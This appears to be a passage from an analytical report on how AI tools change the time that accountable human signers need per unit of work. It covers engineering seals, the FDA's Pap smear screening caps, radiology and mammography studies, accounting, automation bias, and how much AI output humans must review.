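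NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), prepared for its August meeting, describes a rise in reports of forged seals and in online brokers who sell "sealed" engineering work, some of it under the seals of invented engineers. A committee proposed defining a seal as a sign that the engineer is in "responsible control" of the document, but acknowledged that new definitions would not stop the fraud. It also discussed replacing images of seals with the kind of authentication that banks use. Better authentication would prove who signed a drawing, but not that the signer had supervised the design.

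Professional societies also want people to stay responsible for work done with AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) says that AI cannot replace an engineer's judgment and cannot be held accountable. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants the people who build or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states required this, a building designed with AI might need one accountable person for the software and another for the drawings.

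### Whether an engineer can be in charge of a design that a model produced

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered such a case in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, used AI to draft a report on a pollutant and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checked the report's facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

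The board decided that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of them. The board found that the report had stayed under Engineer A's direction and control because Engineer A checked it thoroughly, although it criticized the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out citations. In both tasks Engineer A supplied the information, let the AI write a draft and then reviewed it, and the main difference was how careful the review was. The board quoted NSPE's rule against late review, but its decision on the report suggests that a thorough check of an AI's draft can be enough, at least for written work.

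Texas's approach leads to a similar result and has some precedent. About 35 years ago, the ethics board accepted that engineers could seal drawings from computer-aided design systems. In a later case, it found that an engineer acted unethically by buying a design program on CD-ROM and using it to offer services in a field where he or she had no experience. Engineers could therefore use software to work faster, but not to practice in specialties that were new to them.

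The argument against treating AI as ordinary software is that AI can make the decisions that define responsible charge. A conventional program calculates the stress in a beam that the engineer chose, whereas a generative model might choose the beam, its spacing and the whole structural system. An engineer who first sees those choices in a finished drawing is in the same position as the late reviewer whom NSPE excludes from responsible charge, even if they wrote the prompt.

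The ethics board advises engineers to direct an AI as they would an intern. The engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the AI's recommendations, and accepts a design only after understanding it. A firm could do this in stages, with the engineer approving the structural system before the AI sizes the beams. Florida's rule seems to allow this because it lets engineers approve decisions that others propose.

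But the comparison with an intern is imperfect, because a supervisor learns an intern's strengths and weaknesses over months, while a model's abilities can change with the next version. If Florida's requirement to know what the technical staff can do applies to software at all, the engineer would have to test each version to meet it. An engineer who buys a model could not answer yes to North Carolina's question about having trained whoever does the work.

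North Carolina's guidelines leave the most room for disagreement. If "capable of reproducing" means that the engineer knows how to do the design without AI, the requirement adds little time to each project. If the engineer has to redo the design to show this, AI saves no time. In the invented office, the engineer would spend about 20 hours per design under the first reading, and 20 hours plus all of the design work under the second. The wording favors the first reading, because the guidelines require the ability to reproduce the output and separately call for engineers to review and validate it.

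An engineer can probably be in responsible charge of a design produced by a model by setting the constraints, approving the main decisions as the work proceeds and being able to explain them afterwards. These tasks take most of the hours in the table. Replacing the designers with a model would free the 40 hours a year the engineer spends on each designer, so the engineer could handle 75 designs a year instead of 60. Any larger gain would have to come from software that shortens the engineer's own tasks.

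## Adjusting a legal cap for a tool: Pap smear screening

American regulators have recalculated the legal limit on how many cervical smear slides one person may screen, to account for software that does part of the work. Their approach is a useful model for anyone who has to adjust a ratio for AI.

### What the limit covers

A Pap test looks for cervical cancer and for changes that could lead to it. The laboratory puts a sample of cells on a glass slide, and a specialist called a cytologist, or screener, searches the slide for abnormal ones. If the screener finds none, the result usually goes out on the screener's judgment alone. A pathologist, who is a doctor, reviews the abnormal cases. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that 73% of cases at a large Dallas laboratory had only one reviewer.

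Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces the American limit to a 1987 newspaper exposé of "Pap mills" that pushed screeners to rush. Some laboratories paid by the slide or set quotas of more than 200 a day. Congress passed a law in 1988, and the rules under it limited each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Screeners must take at least eight hours to read 100 slides.

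One inspector, Robert Bredt, told Paxton that a person who screened a single slide all year could break the rule by finishing it in four minutes, because the limit is proportional to the hours worked, at 4.8 minutes a slide. If a screener goes over the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day.

The number 100 came from expert opinion, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official. The rules also require each laboratory to set a personal limit for every screener and review it every six months. Bredt estimated that laboratories set the limit at the full 100 for 95% to 99% of screeners.

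### Why 100 became 200

In 2003 the FDA approved the first imager, Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System. An imager scans the slide and picks out the small areas, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. Hologic's machine shows the screener 22 fields per slide, and a competing imager, FocalPoint, approved in 2008, shows 10. If the fields look normal, the screener reports the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If anything looks abnormal, or the sample seems inadequate, the screener must examine the whole slide, which is called a full manual review.

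The first labels allowed 200 slides a day on Hologic's imager and 170 on FocalPoint. Tarik Elsheikh (2012), a pathologist who presented the evidence to a federal advisory committee, showed that the manufacturers had calculated such speeds from trials with much shorter workdays. At one laboratory in Hologic's trial, screeners averaged the equivalent of 204 slides in eight hours, but they worked about 4.5 hours a day and examined about 115. At another, where they worked 7.8 hours, the equivalent was 109. In the FocalPoint trial, no screener worked more than five hours a day, and the fastest, at a rate equivalent to 172 slides in eight hours, examined about 104. A screener who tires in the afternoon would not keep up these speeds for a full day.

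### The counting rule

The labels also didn't explain how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Government inspectors counted one way, while inspectors from the College of American Pathologists accepted 200 slides as long as the laboratory recorded imager work separately. According to Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, government inspectors also found that both devices had trouble with unsatisfactory slides and certain types of abnormal cell. In July 2010 the FDA published a single method:

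- a slide on which the screener examines only the selected fields counts as 0.5
- a slide that gets only a full manual review counts as 1
- a slide that gets both counts as 1.5

The total may not exceed 100 a day. In minutes, the three kinds of slide count as 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2.

Suppose that a share r of slides needs a full manual review after the fields. The remaining share, 1 − r, counts as half a slide each, so the average count is

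0.5 × (1 − r) + 1.5 × r = 0.5 + r

and the daily limit is 100 ÷ (0.5 + r).

| Share of slides needing full review (r) | Average count per slide | Daily limit | Minutes allowed per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 200 | 2.4 |
| 15% | 0.65 | 154 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 143 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 67 | 7.2 |

When r, the share of slides needing full review, is 50%, a screener's legal limit is the same with or without the imager. Above 50%, the limit is lower with the imager. The 170 slides allowed by the original label would now be legal only if r stayed below about 9%. A screener using these imagers could reach 200 only on a day when every slide looked normal, because any abnormal field triggers a full review.

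Some people in the field thought 1.5 was too high. They argued that a screener who has just studied the fields already has an impression of the slide, so the full review should bring the total count to 1. Bredt saw some merit in this. With a total of 1, the average would be 0.5 + 0.5r and the limit at r = 20% would be 167 instead of 143.

### Whether the limit was too high

The trials behind the first labels had not recorded how long each slide took, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later set out to measure this. CDC's *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* planned a time study and a survey of all 1,245 American cytology laboratories, and Gutierrez presented times for 102 screeners in 2016. The median time for slides that got only a full manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the limit of 100 implies. But he noted that the limit might have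 had to fall below 100 if regulators had based it on the 75th-percentile time for those slides. Whether 100 is too high therefore depends partly on how many screeners the limit is meant to suit.

He also proposed replacing the fixed counts with personal ones. The imager's software would start everyone at the median times and then update each screener's counts from their work over the previous two to four weeks. But a screener who rushed would get a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping the personal times within a range, such as the middle half of the times in the study, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. The FDA still used the fixed counts in 2024.

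The American Society of Cytopathology thought the limit was too high for imagers. In 2011 its task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, as counted under the federal rule, and four other professional bodies endorsed this. The recommendations, as published in CAP Today, also limit screening to seven hours a day and call for a full manual review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. If 20% of slides get a full review, a count of 70 works out to 100 slides a day, compared with the legal maximum of 143.

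The evidence came from two studies in which screeners using imagers increased their pace over three phases. Elsheikh reports that above 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, did fewer full reviews, found fewer abnormal slides and missed more of them. Because both studies followed the same people as they sped up, the decline can't be due to slower screeners being more skilled. But laboratories don't have to follow the recommendations, and the federal maximum is still 100 slides a day.

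The minimum share of full reviews matters because the screener controls r. Each slide sent for full review uses as much of the daily limit as two more slides examined by fields alone. A laboratory that wants more output therefore benefits when its screeners send fewer slides for full review. The federal formula has no minimum for r.

New York's limit is stricter than the federal limit of 100 slides a day. According to the Wadsworth Center, the state allows 80 Pap slides a day, or up to 100 slides in total when other kinds of specimen are included. A laboratory director may approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener who examines only Pap slides. In August 2026 the state proposed matching the federal limit by raising its general limit to 100 and removing the 96-slide exception. A laboratory with 400 slides a day to examine by hand would then need at least four screeners instead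 of five. The proposal would keep the requirement to assess people every three months during their first year with an imager.

### The AI system of 2024

In early 2024 the FDA authorized Hologic's Genius system, which uses AI to select cells from a digital scan of the whole slide. The screener sees a gallery of 30 images and can open 30 more or move around the scan. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the system's instructions for use, requires the screener to look at every image in the gallery because the software does not rank them.

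The FDA kept the counts of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but the system changes which slides need a full review. An abnormal cell no longer triggers one, and the screener goes back to the glass slide only when unsure of the diagnosis. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* gives an example with 180 cases reviewed on screen and six reviewed both ways, for a count of 99. Here r is about 3%, so the daily limit is about 188 cases, almost a third more than the 143 allowed with an older imager and r at 20%.

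The evidence for authorization came from a trial of 1,994 slides at four laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams of a screener and a pathologist read the same slides by microscope, then with the older imager, and then with the AI, with at least two weeks between readings. A separate panel decided the correct diagnosis for each slide. The table shows how often the teams correctly identified cancer or high-grade changes, the kind most likely to become cancer.

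| Method | High-grade or cancer slides identified | Other slides correctly placed below high-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| Older imager | 77.9% | 96.6% |
| AI system | 81.5% | 94.8% |

The AI helped the teams find more serious disease but also led to more false alarms. At one laboratory, however, using the microscope, the teams caught 93.2% of slides with any abnormality, compared with 87.7% using the AI. Among the 96 readings of cancer slides, the teams called four normal with the AI and one by microscope, although these numbers are too small to establish a difference.

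The FDA's evidence on workload is more limited. Hologic timed 12 screeners using the AI, and their median times per case ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. Counting each case as half a slide allows 144 seconds per case, and 11 of the 12 screeners had medians below that. The middle of the 12 medians is about 101 seconds, and at that pace 200 cases take 5.6 hours. But medians don't show how long the slowest cases take. One screener with a median of 104 seconds took almost 11 minutes or longer on one case in twenty.

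FDA found almost no relationship between a screener's speed and accuracy. But 12 people are too few to show much, and FDA compared different people, whereas the studies behind the society's recommendations tracked the same people as they sped up. The screeners in Hologic's trial also fitted the reviews around other work, so the trial did not test how accurate anyone is at 200 cases a day. The trials of the older imagers had the same gap. However, Hologic's trial may have understated speed, because over 30% of its slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening, and abnormal slides probably take longer.

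### Hologic's claim of half the time

Hologic's product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, cites "independent studies" for a saving of about 50% in review time per case. It also advertises the half-slide count as a way to increase workload. The sources cited for that claim include Hologic's own instructions for use and a University of Michigan study co-written by a Hologic employee. The page lists savings of 46% and 60% over a microscope at two laboratories, and of 49% and 50% over the older imager at two others. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the older imager already saves time.

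Two of the four studies give the screeners' times separately from the pathologists'. *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep Pap test screening* (Cantley, Jing and colleagues, 2024) is the Michigan study. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025) is the study from the Dallas laboratory, and two of its authors work for Hologic.

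| Source | Compared with | Minutes per case before | Minutes per case with AI | Cases in eight hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal counting rule | Microscope | 4.8 | 2.4 | 200 |
| Cantley and colleagues | Microscope | 7.1 | 3.8 | 126 |
| Murphy and colleagues | Older imager | 2.2 | 1.1 | 444 |

Both studies support a saving of about half, but they differ on how many cases a person can screen. A screener would fall far short of 200 cases in eight hours at Michigan's pace, but would reach the legal limit after about three and a half hours at the Dallas pace. Michigan's screeners had only a day and a half of training on the system, and about half of their cases were abnormal. In Dallas, most cases were normal, and the screeners worked without the patients' clinical information, which takes time to read.

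There is similar evidence from outside the company. The review *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes what it calls an independent validation on 890 Pap tests, in which each slide took 37 to 77 seconds instead of three to five minutes.

### What happened to staffing

The Dallas laboratory switched to the AI system in August 2024, and Weatherhead and colleagues, one of whom is a Hologic employee, compared its records for 512,177 cases before and after. Screeners reviewed about 750 cases a day in both periods, but the number of screeners working each day fell from 10.4 to 8.1. Cases per screener rose 27%, from 74.5 to 94.7. Halving review time would have doubled cases per screener if screeners did nothing else, but they also do other work, and some of it, such as rechecking colleagues' slides, still takes place at the microscope.

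The paper also reports an average individual increase of 53.5% among eight screeners who worked there throughout, though their combined daily cases rose by 41%. The four more experienced screeners handled about 11% more cases, and the four newer ones nearly doubled their output. The newer group had started only seven months before the switch, so some of their gain probably came from learning the job.

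These records make it possible to check the adjusted cap against real staffing. The laboratory doesn't publish its share of full reviews, so the calculation assumes 20% with the older imager and none with the AI.

| | Older imager | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 748 | 758 | +1% |
| Legal limit per screener | 143 | 200 | +40% |
| Fewest screeners the law allows | 5.2 | 3.8 | −28% |
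| Screeners actually working | 10.4 | 8.1 | −22% |

Estimates based on the cap predicted the fall in staffing fairly well but gave only about half the actual number of screeners in both periods. Scaling the measured 74.5 cases per screener by the change in the cap would have worked better in this laboratory. It gives 104 cases per screener and 7.3 screeners, much closer to the actual 8.1. One laboratory isn't enough to show that this method works in general, and a different assumption about full reviews would change the result.

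The switch also created more work for pathologists, which the screeners' cap does not measure. The share of negative results fell from 93.8% to 91.8%, and pathologists' reviews rose from 106 to 145 a day. Fewer pathologists were on duty each day, and average reviews per pathologist nearly doubled, from 24.5 to 47.3. Weatherhead and colleagues did not compare the extra abnormal results with biopsies, so some may be false alarms.

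## Measuring how much signer time AI tools save

Under US regulations, a cervical smear slide counts as half a slide when software picks out the parts to examine. Radiologists, auditors and engineers have no such rule, so an estimator has to work out the change in signer time per unit, t, from studies of people using the tools. The first thing to check in each study is whose time it measured, because often it was not the signer's.

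### Whose time the tool saves

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested a program that drafts chest X-ray reports at three Chinese hospitals. For each of 296 patients, one junior radiologist edited the program's draft while another wrote a report without it. Juniors took an average of 121 seconds with the draft and 148 without it, a saving of 18%. Expert raters also scored the assisted reports slightly higher for quality. A senior radiologist, who is the accountable signer, then reviewed, revised and finalized the reports. The 18% does not include the senior's time.

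Suppose the senior needs 60 seconds to check each report (an invented figure). Each senior can then finalize 60 reports an hour with or without the program. Supplying those reports takes about 2.5 juniors without it and 2.0 with it, so the program cuts staff per signer by a fifth but doesn't change output per signer. If the better drafts also let the senior finish in 50 seconds, output per signer would rise to 72 an hour, and each senior would need 2.4 juniors.

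### The capacity formula

Even a tool that helps the signer directly usually speeds up only part of the job. Let a be the share of the signer's time per unit that goes on checking, and s the share of that checking time the tool saves. The time per unit falls from t to t × (1 − a × s), so in the same number of hours the signer can cover

1 ÷ (1 − a × s)

times as many units. If checking takes 60% of the signer's time and the tool saves 15% of it, a × s is 0.09, and 1 ÷ 0.91 is about 1.10. The signer can cover 10% more work, or a firm with a fixed workload needs 9% fewer signers.

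The table shows the extra output for other values. The last column assumes that the tool reduces checking time to zero.

| Share of time spent checking (a) | s = 15% | s = 25% | s = 50% | s = 90% | s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +5% | +8% | +18% | +37% | +43% |
| 60% | +10% | +18% | +43% | +117% | +150% |
| 100% | +18% | +33% | +100% | +900% | No limit |

If an AI tool speeds up only checking, a signer who spends 30% of their time on it can produce at most 43% more, however good the tool is. The same limit is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program can run when only part of it is sped up.

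The share a should include only work that grows with the number of units, because H, the signer's available hours, already excludes fixed duties such as training. A British consultant radiologist, for example, spends 48% of working time reporting scans. If the other 52% is all fixed duties, a tool that saves 15% of reporting time lets the consultant report 18% more scans. If the other 52% all grows with the number of patients, as discussing cases with other doctors does, a is 0.48 and the gain is only 8%.

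The formula can also be used to calculate a from a known rise in output. At the Dallas cytology laboratory, s was about 50% and cases per screener rose by 27%, so a works out to about 43%.

### Trials that removed a second reader

The largest savings with good evidence on quality come from breast cancer screening, where many countries require two radiologists to read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

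DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography* reports 48,444 fewer readings in the AI group, a 44% drop from about 110,000 to 61,000 for some 53,000 women. The review fraction, f, fell from about 200% to 115%. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader. If each reading took as long as before, radiologists could cover 1.8 times as many women in the same hours.

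The trial counted readings, not minutes, so the saving in time would be smaller if radiologists reading alone took longer because no one else would check. The AI group also had 65 more consensus meetings, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, and doctors recalled 94 more women because of mammogram findings. Both increases are small compared with 48,444 readings.

Lund reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers. A stricter test of quality is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other (1.76 per 1,000). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer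 with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, so it passed. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

Other programs have had smaller savings. In Denmark, readers' workload fell by 33.5% after the national program introduced AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false positives fell. In a British study described by HospiMedica, AI replaced the second reader. On past mammograms, it would have cut readings by 32%, from 288,616 to 195,983. In live use at 12 London sites, the AI recalled more women than the program's target allowed, and its recall rate stayed higher after the researchers adjusted it.

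Replacing a reader with AI also creates work, because someone has to arbitrate when the human and the AI disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which arbitration rose by 38% when AI replaced the second radiologist. In another evaluation, human readings fell by 41% and arbitration rose by 11%. Simply halving the number of readings will therefore underestimate how many signers are needed.

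These savings are only available where the rules or customs call for two readers, and most scans have only one.

### AI drafts for a radiologist who still reads everything

For the more common case of a single signer, the best evidence comes from Northwestern University's 12 hospitals, where a generative model drafts reports on X-rays and the radiologist edits them. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using these drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written just before they started using the model. Average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160, with a margin of error from about 4% to 27%. Radiologists without the drafts didn't get faster over the same period, so a department-wide speed-up doesn't explain the result.

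Radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Corrections to signed reports were about equally rare, with 16 before and 17 after. The correction counts are weak evidence because mistakes are corrected only when someone notices them.

The team estimates that the drafts reduced the work from 79 radiologist shifts to 67. That matches 29 seconds saved on each of 11,980 reports, which is 98 hours, or about 12 eight-hour shifts. The paper also gives a saving of "over 63" hours, which does not fit its other figures. The radiologists were not a random sample, and the researchers did not follow them long enough to see whether the hospitals needed fewer shifts.

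Northwestern University (2025) was more enthusiastic in its publicity, using "It doubled our efficiency" as a heading and describing the drafts as 95% complete. Doubling would require a time saving of 50%, over three times what the study found. Radiologists also edited the drafts more heavily than "95% complete" suggests. For every 100 words in the draft, they typically added, deleted or replaced 31 in reports on chest X-rays and 63 in reports on other body parts. Individual radiologists may well have doubled their speed, but staffing depends on the average.

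The gain was bigger on more complex scans. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) reports conference results from the same university covering 52,230 CT scans in early 2025. The drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the total, and the rate of later corrections did not change. *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 39,323 scans at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, where software that looks for small growths called nodules in chest CT scans saved less time. According to AuntMinnie, the median reporting time fell from 21.3 minutes in the year before the software arrived to 18.2 minutes in the year after.

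At Erasmus's volume of roughly 21,000 scans a year, the researchers value the saving at about half a full-time radiologist. Their figure is easy to check. Saving 3.1 minutes on each scan frees about 1,085 hours, which is half a job if a year has about 2,000 hours and 0.7 of one if it has 1,500. (Multiplying a difference between medians by the number of scans is only approximate.)

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect at a Singapore hospital. Eight experienced radiologists reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first without AI and then, at least four weeks later, with it. The AI listed possible findings, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each one to build the report. Median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI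 rated normal. For the most urgent cases, it fell only from 3 minutes to 1.9 minutes.

Several features of the study probably inflate the 73% saving. The radiologists had seen every X-ray before, and they had to use the tool whether or not it suited the case. The two sessions used different computer systems to record times. Above all, the researchers did not test accuracy. They point out that radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggestions in 47% of cases, so the radiologists weren't simply accepting its output. But they added something the AI had missed in only 3% of cases, and no one checked whether other cases needed additions too.

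Results from small laboratory tests vary widely too. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, one specialist wrote reports on 30 brain scans 35% faster with AI. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which introduces a new model, gives an average of 26 minutes per CT scan without the model and 13 with it. The paper describes these findings as preliminary and calls for separate evaluation of accuracy and safety. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists used the same tool. One was 27% faster, one 11% faster and one 9% slower, and the overall saving of 8% could have been due to chance.

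### When the tool takes time instead of saving it

One radiologist in that test slowed down, and a similar slowdown occurred at Erasmus. Emergency scans there took 7% longer after the software arrived, even though chest specialists became 25% faster.

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had installed software for finding lung nodules. Because the software only helps with chest scans, the researchers used reports on other parts of the body as a comparison. Across both hospitals, drafting a chest report took 0.86 minutes longer with AI than expected from the comparison reports. At one hospital, drafting time rose by 0.9 minutes in the first year, which could be chance. But at the other, it fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.6 by the second year, a saving of 28%.

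The researchers think that radiologists new to the software spend extra time double-checking it, and that the second hospital adapted faster because its staff were more experienced. If so, a study of the first few months will understate the long-run saving. But these times are again for junior radiologists, and seniors still had to review the reports.

Signers can also find that a good draft saves them very little time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were keeping to their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only 8% of the content, but they did not feel that they had saved much time. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox": a doctor who is responsible for the report has to verify all of it, however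 little needs changing. The study is very small and relied on the doctors' impressions instead of measured times. But it explains why the share of text that needs no editing is a poor estimate of s. Drafts save writing time, which is a small part of the work for a signer who spends most of the time examining the evidence.

False alarms can also add work. In *Balancing the Load*, Siddiqui (2026) argues that a radiologist who disagrees with an AI's finding may be legally required to explain why in the report. Siddiqui, who runs a company that sells imaging AI, does not estimate how long these explanations take.

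### Accountants and auditors

In accounting, the best field data cover people who prepare accounts, not the partners who sign audits. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studied 79 small and medium-sized firms that use AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, which means about 35% less time per client if their hours stayed the same. CFO Brew (2025) reports that they also moved up to 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week from routine tasks to higher-level ones, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The earlier close can't be converted into hours of work saved, because much of the closing period may be spent waiting for information.

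The firms chose to adopt AI, so they may have been better run or growing faster than those that didn't. Choi and Xie added an experiment with randomly assigned AI, partly to address this problem. Even if AI caused the whole gain, it would mostly change the number of staff per signer, because somebody still has to review the books.

Published figures show little sign that AI has changed the balance between partners and staff in audits. If partners worked 44 of an audit's 1,000 hours and AI removed a fifth of everyone else's, the partners' share would rise from 4.4% to 5.4%. At the largest British firms, partners' share of hours barely moved over the three years to 2026. At PwC's American firm, the number of staff per engagement leader apparently rose, though automating junior work should reduce it.

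Possible explanations are that AI hasn't cut staff hours much yet, that partners' hours have fallen about as fast as everyone else's, and that firms have spent the saved hours on more testing. A share of hours can't show which is right, and only the first and third would leave the partner's hours per audit unchanged. Audit time records also don't show a, so an estimator has no value for it. Using the 15% from radiology would be wrong, and the safest assumption for audit partners is that t has not changed.

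### Comparing the gains

The multipliers in the table apply only if the signer spends all the freed time on more units of the same work, so they are upper limits for someone with other duties.

| Study | What the AI did | Saving | Units per signing hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Gommers and colleagues | Removed the second reader for most scans | 44% of readings | 1.8 times | Counts readings, not minutes |
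| British screening, HospiMedica | Replaced the second reader | 32% of readings | 1.5 times | More women recalled in live use |
| X-ray drafts, Huang and colleagues | Sped up the signer | 15.5% of time | 1.2 times | Not randomized |
| CT drafts, Carey | Sped up the signer | Nearly 25% of time | 1.3 times | Not randomized, conference results |
| Chest CT software, Hall | Sped up the signer | 15% of time | 1.2 times | Before-and-after study at one hospital |
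| Chest X-rays, Sridharan and colleagues | Sped up the signer | 73% of time | 3.8 times | Accuracy not tested |
| X-ray drafts, Bai and colleagues | Sped up junior staff | 18% of juniors' time | Unknown | Signer not timed |
| Lung nodule software, Liu and colleagues | Slowed junior staff at first, then sped them up at one hospital | From 0.9 minutes lost to 2.7 saved | Unknown | Signer not timed |
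| Accounting software, Choi and Xie | Sped up staff who prepare accounts | About 35% of time per client | Unknown | Firms chose to adopt it |

AI tools removed a reader only in the two screening studies. A program can make that gain only once, because going from two readers to one at most halves the work, and it can't cut further while a rule requires a human to see every case. Faster reading has no such limit, and the two kinds of gain multiply. If a screening program removed 44% of readings and made each remaining one 15% faster, its radiologists could cover 2.1 times as many women.

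The three hospital studies suggest that AI tools save 15% to 25% of reporting time for a signer who must examine everything. Newer models may do better, since Northwestern's X-ray model dates from 2023 and has about 200 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The Singapore result is some evidence that much larger savings are possible on simple cases, but using its 73% figure in an estimate would mean assuming that 12 seconds is long enough to check a normal chest X-ray.

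### Signers who miss more when the AI is wrong

A signer can also save time by trusting the tool too much. Researchers call this automation bias and test for it by deliberately showing people wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rates were 80% and 20%.

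At those rates, if an AI is wrong about 50 of every 1,000 cases, an experienced signer would get 27 of those 50 wrong and an inexperienced one 40. A signature from either would look the same to a patient or a court. The calculation probably overstates the harm, because the signers would have got some of the 50 wrong without AI too.

The benefit of experience varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a normal rating 23% of the time with AI and 63% without it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. Each group made only 30 of these ratings, so the result is rough. Accountants seem to show a similar pattern. According to Stanford's business school, senior accountants in Choi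 and Xie's study stepped in when the software was unsure, while junior ones tended to accept its output even when it flagged uncertainty.

EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a Munich study in which five radiologists with one to six years' experience read X-rays of 1,200 patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools. With the tools, three of the five read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists reported more false positives with certain tools.

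People are sometimes more skeptical of a machine than of a colleague. In the breast screening study that compared AI and human first readers, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (81% versus 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms than human readers did.

Signers' habits can also change as they get used to a tool. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* covers an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays about 25% faster with AI drafts and accepted more of the drafts unedited over time. They may have learned that the drafts were reliable or started checking them less carefully, and either change would lower t.

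Planting mistakes in AI drafts can show whether signers save time without checking less carefully. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited simulated AI drafts of chest CT reports, half of which contained deliberate errors. Their average time fell from 573 seconds to 435, or 24%, with no significant loss of accuracy. With only three radiologists, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase in errors. A firm could run the same test on its own signers before reducing their number.

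## Deciding how much AI output a human must check

In the hospital studies, AI tools saved radiologists 15% to 25% of their reporting time. Checking one report in ten instead of every report would save 90%, if each check took as long as before. The review fraction, f, can therefore change the number of signers far more than a faster tool can. It also depends less on technology than signer time per unit, t, does, because a regulator or a firm chooses f.

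### Four ways to check

A signer can check every item before use, every item after use, a random sample, or only the items that the AI escalates to a person instead of deciding itself.

| What the signer checks | Review fraction (f) | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every item before release | 100% | Stops the errors that the signer notices |
| Every item after release | 100% | Lets the signer correct errors if there is still time |
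| A random sample after release | Anywhere from almost 0% up | Measures how common errors are but corrects few of them |
| Only escalated items | The share that the AI escalates | Stops errors in escalated cases and none in the rest |

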